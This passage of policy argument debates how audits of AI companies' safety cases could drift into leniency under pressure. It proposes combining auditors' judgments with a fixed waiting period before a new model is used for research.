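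This answers the objection about lateness fairly well but doesn't fully answer the one about pressure. If nobody can make a convincing case, honest auditors would refuse every model from every company, and the requirement would amount to a ban. American carmakers faced a ban like that in the 1970s when they couldn't meet the new emission standards, and the courts, the regulator and Congress all gave way. AI auditors would probably give way sooner, since they could accept a slightly weaker argument each time without anyone changing the law.

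Fixed limits, however, apply equally to careful and careless companies and may be too long or too short. A law could combine them with auditors' judgments. A company would have to wait a set time before using any new model for research, whatever the auditors thought of it, and make its safety case during the wait. If the auditors were too lenient, the company's staff and outside testers would still have had that time to find what the auditors missed.
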